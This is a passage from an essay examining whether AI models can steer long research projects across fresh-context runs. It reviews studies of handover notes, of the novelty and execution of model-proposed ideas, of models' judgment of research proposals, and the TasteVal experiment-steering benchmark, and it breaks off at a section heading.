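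Alex Zhu raised a different doubt in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for sudden insights. Zhu accepted that explicit steps were enough to check Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians had verified most of them, but he saw no reason to think such steps could reproduce the intuitions that led to those results. If he is right, a summary might allow a fresh model to judge a proposed experiment but not to think of it.

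A reader replied that the stories exaggerate. The mathematician Bruce Berndt, who proved the thousands of theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. According to a well-known story, Ramanujan remarked from his hospital bed that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. Berndt says Ramanujan had written this down years earlier. The reader argued that people who spend hundreds or thousands of hours on one area of mathematics begin to see such connections quickly. This account makes the intuition less mysterious, but the intuition still depends on those hours of experience. Training can supply that experience for mathematics or statistics in general, but not for a dataset that the laboratory assembled last month.

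Wei Dai, a computer engineer, questioned how easily intuition can be made explicit. Christiano had assumed that HCH could understand what another computation knows with only slightly more effort than it takes to run it. Dai replied in a comment on Zhu's post that HCH might first have to reverse-engineer the computation, which could require untangling opaque algorithms and even developing new theory, so the effort could grow much faster than the computation itself. Another reader suggested a weaker version for one use of the idea, in which HCH would treat anything it could not understand within a fixed budget as a problem and accept only the rest.

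The week-nine model faces a small version of Dai's difficulty on Friday. After reading forty logs, it may suspect that no probe will work on the medical data, yet need another week to work out why. It can still record the suspicion as a prediction, such as a 20% chance that the next repair will work. The week-ten model may need only that number for its immediate decision, especially if the record shows how often earlier predictions came true. The number becomes less useful when something changes. If the laboratory buys better medical data in week eleven, nobody will know whether the 20% still applies, because nobody knows what it was based on.

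### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought's Relay experiment resembles the weekly runs more closely than Christiano's tree does. According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), this short project was meant to explore which strategies people would come up with when the software did not force them to use questions and answers. Buck Shlegeris had the original idea, and Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans described the results in *Solving math problems by relay* (2020).

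The players were 103 volunteer programmers, and the tasks came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. The first player received a problem, worked on it for ten minutes, and left code and a shared document of notes. The next player, who had seen none of this before, continued from there. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The groups started 40 problems and solved four.

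This result is weak evidence against handovers. The players spent a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many problems received less time than one person might have needed. Only 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people. The players were also new to the format and were not rigorously compared with people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players on problems like these.

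The individual chains are more informative. The longest had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on a single problem. They made substantial progress but never got the answer, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody fixed. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which by then were too complicated to grasp in the ten minutes each player had. A fresh-context model may be less attached to old decisions, as the investment experiments with business students suggested, but many new players missed this bug because none had time to check the code thoroughly. The AI researcher has five days and could test all the inherited code, but it would need a reason to spend its time that way instead of producing a new result.

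One player later said that the notes sometimes ran to ten pages and listed everything others had tried, but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the entire ten minutes. The player made the most progress when the notes contained a job that did not require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began to label their notes to show others which parts to skip, and on some problems they spent whole turns tidying the document.

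Reading takes up a much smaller share of a weekly run. If the AI researcher spent every Monday morning reading the record, it would use a tenth of its working week, which is a real loss of time but wouldn't prevent it from understanding the project. The player's preference for self-contained jobs is harder to satisfy, because steering research requires an understanding of the whole project. A summary that ends with "write the primality test" works well because an earlier player has already decided that primality is what matters.

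Notes that explain *why* things worked or failed, as Mishra-Sharma's progress file did for his cosmology program, may not always help. *Solving math problems by relay* discusses a study of how people improve a tool over successive users, in which each participant could pass only limited information to the next. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, and the researchers speculated that this was because it led people to stop experimenting too early. A false theory in a handover summary could harm the probe project in the same way. The week-nine model can reduce this danger by recording what it observed separately from what it thinks the cause was, and by naming an experiment that could disprove the explanation.

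## How good are the research ideas that models propose?

Even a perfect handover summary covers only what has happened so far. The week-nine model still has to propose what to try next, relying mostly on the general judgment in its weights. If that judgment produces poor hypotheses, better notes won't make the probe project succeed. Since 2024 several teams have measured the quality of models' research ideas, and their results depend a good deal on how they defined a good idea.

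### Before and after the experiment

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large blind comparison of research ideas from a model and from people. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to each propose a new way of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or factual errors. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, proposed ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the model's ideas and 4.68 for the human ones, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

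The human ideas were a weaker comparison than they could have been. Of the 49 researchers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Their overall scores correlated with their scores for novelty and excitement, but hardly at all with their scores for feasibility. The study therefore measured how much an idea impressed experts on paper, and an unworkable idea could score very well.

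*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports a follow-up in which 43 researchers carried out the ideas. The researchers chose topics they knew, and each was randomly assigned one idea. The model had produced 24 of these ideas and people had produced 19. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method, and they handed in their code and a short paper. Another 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing whose ideas they were.

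| Average score (1–10) | Model ideas, before → after | Change | Human ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the model's ideas, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better. Luck may have raised the model ideas' first scores a little. The 24 model ideas started with an average effectiveness score of 6.0, compared with about 5.5 for all the model ideas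 in the first study, so luck could explain at most about half a point of the 1.9 they lost.

The changes researchers made while carrying out the ideas explain little of the result. They made about three changes per idea in both groups, none to the core method. For six of the model's ideas, they replaced the planned human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money, but excluding those six did not alter the conclusions.

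The more important difference was in the information reviewers had. Many who read only the proposal assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked. One of the model's ideas, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", was not markedly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. These reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

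This should worry a laboratory that plans to train its AI researcher with the approval reward in *MONA*, because that reward depends on an overseer's forecast of how useful a step will be. The expert reviewers in the first study made a similar forecast and overrated the model's ideas. The laboratory could ask for a small experiment before approving a month of work. The result may not apply to current systems, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old and the study covered only prompting methods, which take few resources to test.

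### Matching what researchers did next

Carrying out ideas takes a long time, so later teams looked for a quicker way to judge them by comparing them with published research. For *IdeaTaste*, researchers mostly at Carnegie Mellon University gave language-model agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. They collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with what people in the same areas published between January and August 2026.

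One score measures how much the proposals' citations overlap with those of the 2026 papers. Another compares the ideas part by part, from the problem and motivation to the approach and research plan, and gives more weight to the parts on which human papers rarely agree. Human papers don't match one another perfectly, so the researchers scored the 2026 papers against each other and called the result the human level. The proposals reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas.

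The models were much better at finding the problems that researchers worked on than the solutions those researchers used. For example, some large language models contain many components called "experts", only a few of which are active at a time. A device with little memory loses time fetching experts from storage. One 2026 paper describes retraining the part of the model that selects experts so that it reuses recent ones. Qwen3.8-27B identified the same bottleneck, but proposed leaving the network unchanged and predicting from the prompt which experts to fetch. This counts as a miss on approach, although it might work well.

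To check whether matching was penalizing good but unfashionable ideas, the researchers gave eleven reviewers 192 documents, half proposals and half 2026 papers, without saying which were which. On expected success, proposals that resembled a human paper scored 15 points out of 100 below the papers, while those that resembled none scored 26 points below. The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

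They may be right on average, but the test is not decisive. Reviewers labeled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers, and their suspicions may have affected their scores. Reviewers also had to forecast success from a text, and the execution study showed how unreliable such forecasts can be. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and its overall rating of 47 was close to the papers' 49. A low match is therefore weak evidence about the quality of any one idea. Most of the six models were lighter ones, so stronger systems might do better.

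### A habit of combining

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied what kinds of research ideas models propose. For each of 11,683 published papers, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the human and machine ideas by type.

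About 12% of the human ideas started from the thought that separate lines of work needed connecting, compared with 47–64% of the models' ideas. Unifying or combining existing methods was the main contribution of 5% of the human ideas and 23–39% of the models'. In the researchers' one-sentence summaries, the main verb was "integrate" for about a third of the ideas from two of the models and 2% of those from people. People proposed to "replace" one part of an existing method in 9% of their ideas, compared with 1% for the same two models.

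When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, its share of connecting ideas rose from 50% to 71%. Two models that worked from summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts did not come closer to the human pattern either.

By this measure, a set of ideas is good if it has the same mixture of types as published research. The measure can't be used to judge a particular idea, and some excellent research consists of connecting two fields. The task may also have encouraged the models' preference for making connections, because they were given several papers and asked to find gaps across them, although the preference persisted when the wording changed.

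Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied a related kind of narrowness on a larger scale. They had models generate 219,655 ideas in twelve scientific fields, starting each run from five related papers. They measured how far apart the ideas were by converting the texts into numerical representations that place similar meanings close together. The models' ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers from the same research areas. The ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human papers that cited at least one of them did. About 90% of the ideas introduced a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% introduced a new research question.

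Distance is an odd measure of quality, since an irrelevant idea can be very far from its starting point. The comparison with later papers may also exaggerate the gap, because a human author could cite one of the five papers in passing while working on something else. Tang and Yang therefore also estimated each idea's impact from the citations of the published papers most similar to it. The models scored about 21% below the later human papers, but this estimate is rough. When tested on human papers, it correlated only weakly (0.155) with their actual citations. Four of the five models were small and open. The fifth, GPT-5.4, matched the human papers on estimated impact, though its ideas were even more tightly clustered.

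Staying close to the starting point may not hurt the probe project, because in week nine the laboratory has a fixed question, how to make the probe work on medical answers, and wants new methods for it. The models in Tang and Yang's study were good at producing new methods, or at least different ones. Their tendency not to propose new questions would matter more if the project should stop building a detector and investigate why detectors fail.

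### When ideas are cheap to test

Models have done much better where an experiment can quickly sort good ideas from bad ones. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on agents that devised training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, as measured by public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) also reports that agents outperformed people at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

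Here a good idea is one that raises a score. An agent can succeed despite many bad ideas if it quickly finds out which ones they are, so these results are compatible with the disappointing ones from untested proposals. They are weaker evidence about choosing what to measure, since people had already chosen the problem and the benchmarks. Parts of the probe project also allow quick feedback. The AI researcher can find out within a week whether a change improves accuracy on medical questions, but not whether this kind of lie detector is worth building.

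### What a project loses when every idea is a fresh start

If each week's model proposes the next hypothesis without knowing what earlier models proposed, the laboratory may keep getting the same one. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that scoring ideas one at a time cannot reveal this problem. A thousand ideas may each be new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates.

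There is good evidence that models repeat their ideas. In the first blind study, Si and colleagues had their agent write 4,000 ideas on each topic and found only about 200 distinct ones, even though the prompt listed the titles of all the earlier ideas. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real research tasks, included the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. More than twenty runs on this problem produced methods with different names but the same approach. Each added a small set of trainable weights and penalized changes to whatever mattered for the earlier tasks.

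A second model might help less than one would hope. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same earlier papers, the two models' ideas were more similar to each other than either model's were to the human idea. A laboratory that brings in a different model to challenge the probe project's direction may therefore get a suggestion similar to the first model's.

Giving the model different inputs seems to help more. In a small pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku proposed one research direction for each of 24 scientists based on their profiles, and only four received a direction that closely resembled another scientist's. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic gave each parallel agent a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human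 researchers on an alignment task*, the agents quickly converged on the same ideas without these different starting points, and overly detailed instructions made their results worse.

Weekly runs have an advantage over parallel ones because each model can read what its predecessors proposed. In *IdeaTaste*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 1,136 proposals about automated research with no topic assigned. They covered 36 different tasks, while the same number of human papers covered 200. Assigning topics raised the figure to 125. Also letting later agents read earlier proposals raised it to 192, partly because each proposal then touched on more tasks. Yet the proposals matched human ideas hardly any better than before. So a list of past ideas in the handover summary should reduce repetition, but the laboratory can't count on it to improve the ideas.

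A persistent agent with the same weights would probably have the same habits, though it would remember its own proposals without a list. It would benefit more from knowing how the project's earlier ideas had failed. None of the comparisons with published papers tests this. In these comparisons, researchers give a model some literature and ask it for an idea, which is much more like week one of the probe project than week nine. Chen, Zhao and Cohan acknowledge that real researchers also draw on failed attempts and long-term agendas. The human ideas had also often been through months of revision. Li and Chen (2026) observe in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with.

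In one case they describe, a team wanted a model to turn tables of data into text after seeing only a few hundred examples. The team's first design had one part that copied facts from the table and another that wrote the sentences around them. The better idea came from realizing that a few hundred examples were enough to learn copying but not writing, so the team kept the copying part and replaced the other with an already trained language model.

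This is the kind of local replacement that Chen, Zhao and Cohan found often in human ideas but rarely in the models'. A fresh-context model might also have suggested it if its summary had included which half of the design was failing. If the summary had included only the poor overall score, the model would have had to rely on the literature, where it tends to combine one existing method with another.

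## Can models tell which ideas are worth pursuing?

A model whose own ideas are ordinary could still direct a project well if it could pick the best idea from a list. Carlsmith's billion-dollar example relied on this, since recognizing a good step can be easier than thinking of one. Several recent tests measure this skill by asking a model which of two descriptions of possible research is better, or whether a single proposal is sound. The model has no history with these ideas and remembers nothing from earlier questions, so each question is in effect a very short episode. The week-nine model is in much the same position on Monday morning, when it has two pages to read and must choose between a fourth repair of the probe and a cleaner dataset.

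The tests use different standards for a correct choice. Some check whether the model picks the proposal that experienced researchers prefer, while others check whether it picks the one that succeeds when somebody tries it. A laboratory wants success, but it can rarely measure it for its largest decisions, because nobody spends six months on each alternative to find out which was better.

### Agreement with safety researchers

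Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked whether models can judge proposals for research in AI safety, the probe project's field. They began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have motivated each one. Baig and colleagues discarded some of these questions and added some of their own, ending up with 45, and the same model wrote three new proposals to answer each question.

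Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored these new proposals from 1 to 5, where 5 meant comparable to a proposal from a full-time safety researcher. Each question was assigned to four researchers, who scored alone, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then compare each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

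Researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions, barely above chance, and 49% afterwards, so discussion alone did not help. But when a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised agreement further, to 83% for proposals that answered the same question (though on only 19 comparisons) and 79% for those that answered different ones.

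The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. This gave their estimate of 77% human agreement, which they think is slightly too low. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

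The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen preferences 60% of the time. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to score about 60%. But Fable 5's lead may not be luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and rose by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

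Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, at 69%. If that figure and the 60% come from the same conditions, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When they removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. In the probe project, if the question in the handover summary is how to repair the probe on medical questions, the week-nine model may likewise choose the plan that answers it most directly, even if another plan is better research.

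The low initial agreement also limits how well any model can do by this standard. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because somebody saw a large difference. For an ordinary pair of proposals, one researcher's preference barely predicted another's, so there was no settled expert opinion for a model to match. Many of a laboratory's choices will be similarly close.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Careful reading and a literature search could resolve these disagreements. In 23% they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize. An experiment might settle these. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. No experiment can settle that, so the people running the probe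 project would have to decide how much each matters and include their decision in the handover summary for every new model.

### The next step in a project already under way

The proposals in *TASTE* are for new projects, so choosing among them is more like a decision in week one than in week nine. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested a choice made after some results are in. They gave models the goal of a recent machine-learning paper, the hypotheses it tested and its main results, which together resemble a handover summary. The model then chose between two next steps, one recommended in that paper and the other taken from a similar paper.

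In one example, the project had trained agents to answer scientific questions by searching biomedical papers. The researchers wanted to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations. The alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions. Both ideas sound reasonable, and it is hard to tell from the description which is better.

There were 80 such choices, from 19 papers. Each model saw every choice with its options in both orders, and Trehan and Chopra counted a match only if it picked the authors' option both times. Random guessing would match 25% of the time. The eight models matched on 45.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 67.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the choices. They picked the other option both times in 15.0% to 36.2% of cases, and in the rest their answer changed with the order.

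These scores are clearly better than guessing, but a program that always picked the option closer in meaning to the project description would have scored higher than all of them. It would have matched the authors in 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%, without any research judgment. The authors may also have been wrong about what to do next, so Trehan and Chopra call their measure alignment with the authors rather than accuracy.

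The models often had the same preferences. In 45 of the 80 choices, at least one model consistently preferred the option the authors had not recommended, and in 24 of those 45, at least four of the eight models did. So if the laboratory asked several models to vote on the probe project's next step, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

Models sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. One project had built a system that generated research ideas and carried them out. It could carry out over 90% of its ideas, but it succeeded less often with complicated ones. Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that the system already carried out ideas well and chose to improve something else. GPT-OSS 120B thought, as the authors did, that the failures on complicated ideas were holding the system back. A handover summary can report both success rates accurately without settling whether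 those failures should be the next thing to fix.

Trehan and Chopra also ran a small pilot with ten people, who picked the authors' option in 61.1% of 95 choices. This isn't directly comparable with the models' 45.0–67.5%, because each person saw a pair in only one order, so guessing would have given 50% instead of 25%. If the models had seen each pair once, in a random order, half of their order-dependent answers would have counted as matches, and their scores would have been about 55% to 76%. Even then the comparison is rough, because the pilot used only 23 of the 80 pairs, people could skip a question, and six of the ten had three years or less of experience in machine learning.

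Most of the eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently, but not necessarily better. Several models from the summer of 2026 still performed no better than chance on *TASTE*.

### A tendency to approve

A model choosing between two options has to reject one, but a project director also has to judge single proposals and sometimes turn them down. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this, using papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They selected 1,099 papers whose reviewers broadly agreed on whether the research was sound, then removed the results, leaving the hypothesis and the planned experiments. They asked twelve models whether those experiments could properly test the hypothesis.

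On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, approval fell to 36.2% for sound proposals and 19.9% for unsound ones. The average of the share of sound proposals approved and the share of unsound ones rejected was about 59% with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones, where guessing would give 50%. The strict instructions therefore made the models approve fewer proposals but, on average, did not make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash clearly improved, while GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones and so fell to the level of guessing.

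The ICLR reviewers had read the whole paper, so their scores may partly reflect whether the method worked. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers called unsound, so the reviewers' hindsight doesn't fully explain the bias toward approval. But only one researcher judged each proposal, and the low initial agreement in *TASTE* suggests that a second researcher might often have judged it differently.

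The models could recognize serious flaws. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in sound proposals with ones that did not fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. It was much worse at catching subtle mistakes, which a plausible research plan is more likely to contain.

This matters for the approval reward in *MONA*. A model acting as the overseer might approve almost any plan that looked competent, and training would then strengthen the AI researcher's habit of writing such plans. Having the overseer rank several plans for the same week would be safer, since it could not approve all of them.

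### Where the field went next

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests models' judgment by giving them only papers from before a certain date and comparing their decisions with what researchers published afterwards. Its 500 tasks cover four areas of AI, including language-model agents and image generation. In each task, the model predicts which direction will gain momentum, identifies the bottleneck holding an area back, ranks research options for a team, or chooses a suitable place to publish.

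Tian and colleagues compared plain models with research agents that search and organize the papers before answering. The agents' decisions were easier to trace back to evidence than those of a simpler search system. But they matched later research only modestly better than the plain models' decisions did, and the advantage depended on the task. Agents often cited relevant papers but drew the wrong conclusion from them, for instance by misidentifying the cause of a problem. Adding a check between the evidence and the final decision reduced these mistakes. The week-nine model could add a similar check by writing down which result supports its choice and whether that result also supports the alternative.

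*ForeSci* measures where researchers put their effort, and a popular direction can still fail, so a high score is closer to agreeing with a whole field of experts than to picking directions that succeed. The model also must not see the later papers. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports a score of 0.536 on yes-or-no forecasts of scientific results. When the model could search older web pages, it scored 0.564, a difference that could be due to chance. When it could also search newer pages, it scored 0.779, presumably because some of those pages contained the answers. If the laboratory tests its AI researcher on finished projects, it has to make sure the model has not already read how they ended.

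### Learning from what worked

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) judged ideas by how well they worked when researchers tried them. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers that had tested both on the same benchmarks, and counted the method that won on more benchmarks as the better one. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict the better method, then tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one method published after the model's original training data ended. The model could search older papers before answering.

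This training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the winner from 51.9% to 77.0%. This is the best evidence so far that a laboratory could teach research judgment once, in training, and use it in every later episode. However, the gain depended on the starting model. The same training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

The gain in judgment may be smaller than it looks. Wen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so training could raise the score partly by making the model more consistent. The pairs also came from published papers, whose authors usually choose comparisons that favor their new method. A harder test used then-unpublished projects from the execution study by Si and colleagues. The trained system predicted whether each new idea had beaten an existing method, and it was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing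 would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

Wen and colleagues also asked 25 experts in natural language processing to predict 45 of the outcomes, with five experts for each pair. The majority prediction was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. The system's lead is uncertain because it amounts to only seven pairs. But experts who had worked in these areas did no better than guessing, which shows how hard the task was.

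Individual experts matched the majority in their group 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% or so expected if five people tossed coins. The coin-toss figure is above 50% because each person's vote helps decide what the majority is. The choices the experts agreed on were also no more accurate than coin tosses. For choices like these, a model could learn to match experts perfectly without getting any better at picking methods that work.

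Expert opinion may still be useful. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction, and they were comparing methods that had already looked promising enough to publish. They were also predicting benchmark scores, while the researchers in *TASTE* had to judge whether a question was worth asking, which a benchmark cannot settle. The laboratory can train the AI researcher to choose between two repairs to the probe by using the outcomes of similar choices. But expert judgment may be the best training signal available for deciding whether to stop building a detector and study why detectors fail.

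*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides some further support for training on outcomes. It reports that small models trained on results from public leaderboards matched or outperformed much larger models at comparing ideas. Its experiments cover only natural language processing and do not show whether a research team would get better results by using such a model to choose its projects.

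### Running a small trial first

A model can use earlier results and short trials, as well as descriptions, to choose between ideas. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that had 24 hours on one graphics processor for each of twenty machine-learning tasks. At each step, the agent wrote fifteen possible changes to its best program so far but had time to run only one in full. The researchers compared three ways of choosing it: picking at random, having a language model compare the candidates after reading the earlier programs and their scores, and running five-minute trials before that comparison. They did not train the language model to make these choices, so the experiment measures how much careful selection helps without training on outcomes.

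On a scale where 0 is the worst result from any agent and 1 is the best published result, random choice scored 0.684. Reading and comparing the candidates raised this to 0.711, and adding short trials raised it to 0.729. To measure the most that better selection could help, Foster and colleagues also ran all fifteen candidates at every step and kept the best, without counting the extra time. This scored 0.748, so reading and comparing achieved about 40% of the possible improvement, and adding short trials brought that to about 70%. The evidence for these gains is fairly weak, because each method beat random choice in about 59% of comparisons between single runs, with a margin of error that extended almost to 50%.

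Foster and colleagues also tested selection on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs. In each pair, the right answer was the program that had eventually led to the higher score. Three leading models that only read the programs were right 65–67% of the time. Accuracy was 78.5% with five-minute trials and 84.0% with trials of up to four hours. So five minutes of testing made far more difference than the choice among the three models. The week-nine model could likewise try small versions of two repairs on Monday afternoon before committing the rest of the week to one.

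Small trials can mislead, though. In the same experiments, trials predicted the full result less well when they used only part of the data or left out certain parts of the training procedure. Some options cannot be tested in a small trial at all. For example, an afternoon of work on a cleaner dataset would show very little about whether the dataset will be useful in week twenty.

Records of earlier experiments can help with choices that are impractical to test. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes models that used knowledge from more than 2,600 experiment records to predict which untried changes would work best. Using the predictions to select experiments increased the best improvement found by 15.8% when the records came from the same research setting, and by 11.6% when they came from other settings. Much of the benefit therefore carried over to new projects, but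 some of it depended on having records from the same project.

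## Can models steer a run of experiments and drop dead ends?

A research director makes many choices in a row, and each result changes what is worth doing next. Picking the better of two written proposals tests only part of that job. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a model directs a whole run of experiments on one problem and is scored on what it achieves. This is the most direct measurement so far of how well models steer a run of experiments, although each run lasts days instead of months and the problem never changes.

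### A Researcher that cannot write code

The model under test, called the *Researcher*, describes each experiment in words and leaves the programming to a second model, the *Coder*. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, reports the results but may not suggest what to try next. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder has to report a failure instead of filling the gap. The Researcher never sees the code, but it can read measurements as they arrive, request progress updates, and cancel an experiment that looks hopeless.

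Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can learn the answers in advance, but they published an example task that they did not use. The Researcher has about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, including spam and navigation menus. It must pick 500 million of them to train a small language model, and its score is that model's average prediction error across the nine languages. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share and filters nothing, which provides a baseline for later ideas. The Researcher must then decide whether to use the next few hours to remove spam, change the balance between languages, or try something else.

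Each run is limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor widely used to train AI models, and 120 hours of elapsed time. Only time when the processor is busy counts toward the 40 hours, so the Researcher can think at length between experiments. It runs one experiment at a time and must continue until it reaches one of the two limits.

For comparison, 24 experts took the Researcher's role with the same Coder and budgets. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the *expert baseline*. This baseline is demanding because it compares the best expert attempt with a model's average over six runs.

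The main result is a *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed ÷ processor hours the model needed

Both numbers are times to reach the same score, the final score of whichever run did worse. If an expert ends a 40-hour run with a score that a model reaches after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the model ends its 40 hours with a score that the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the tasks with a geometric mean, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average out to 1x. They first compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5, then convert the result into expert units.

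### Much faster, slightly better

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3x (95% CI 1.15–4.37) and was the only model in the standard setup whose interval lay entirely above 1x. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The confidence interval is wide mainly because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. The multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% CI 1.7–5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before then.

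The models' final scores show no such acceleration. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14. Leading models' results on this scale have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant change in the trend. Both findings can be true if progress slows during a run. Late in such a run, even a slight improvement can take many hours, so a small gain in the final score appears as a large gain in speed.

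A laboratory that is short of processors would value the saved hours, but reaching the same accuracy twice as fast will not produce a working lie detector if every known approach to the probe's medical questions levels off below a useful accuracy. The laboratory would need a new approach, and *TasteVal* provides no example of a model inventing one. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 sort 540 of the models' chosen submissions by originality, and none contained a structural component that was absent from the literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the best tenth of runs. The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 72% combined published components, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% changed the structure of at least one component. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not reward it.

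### Knowing when to stop

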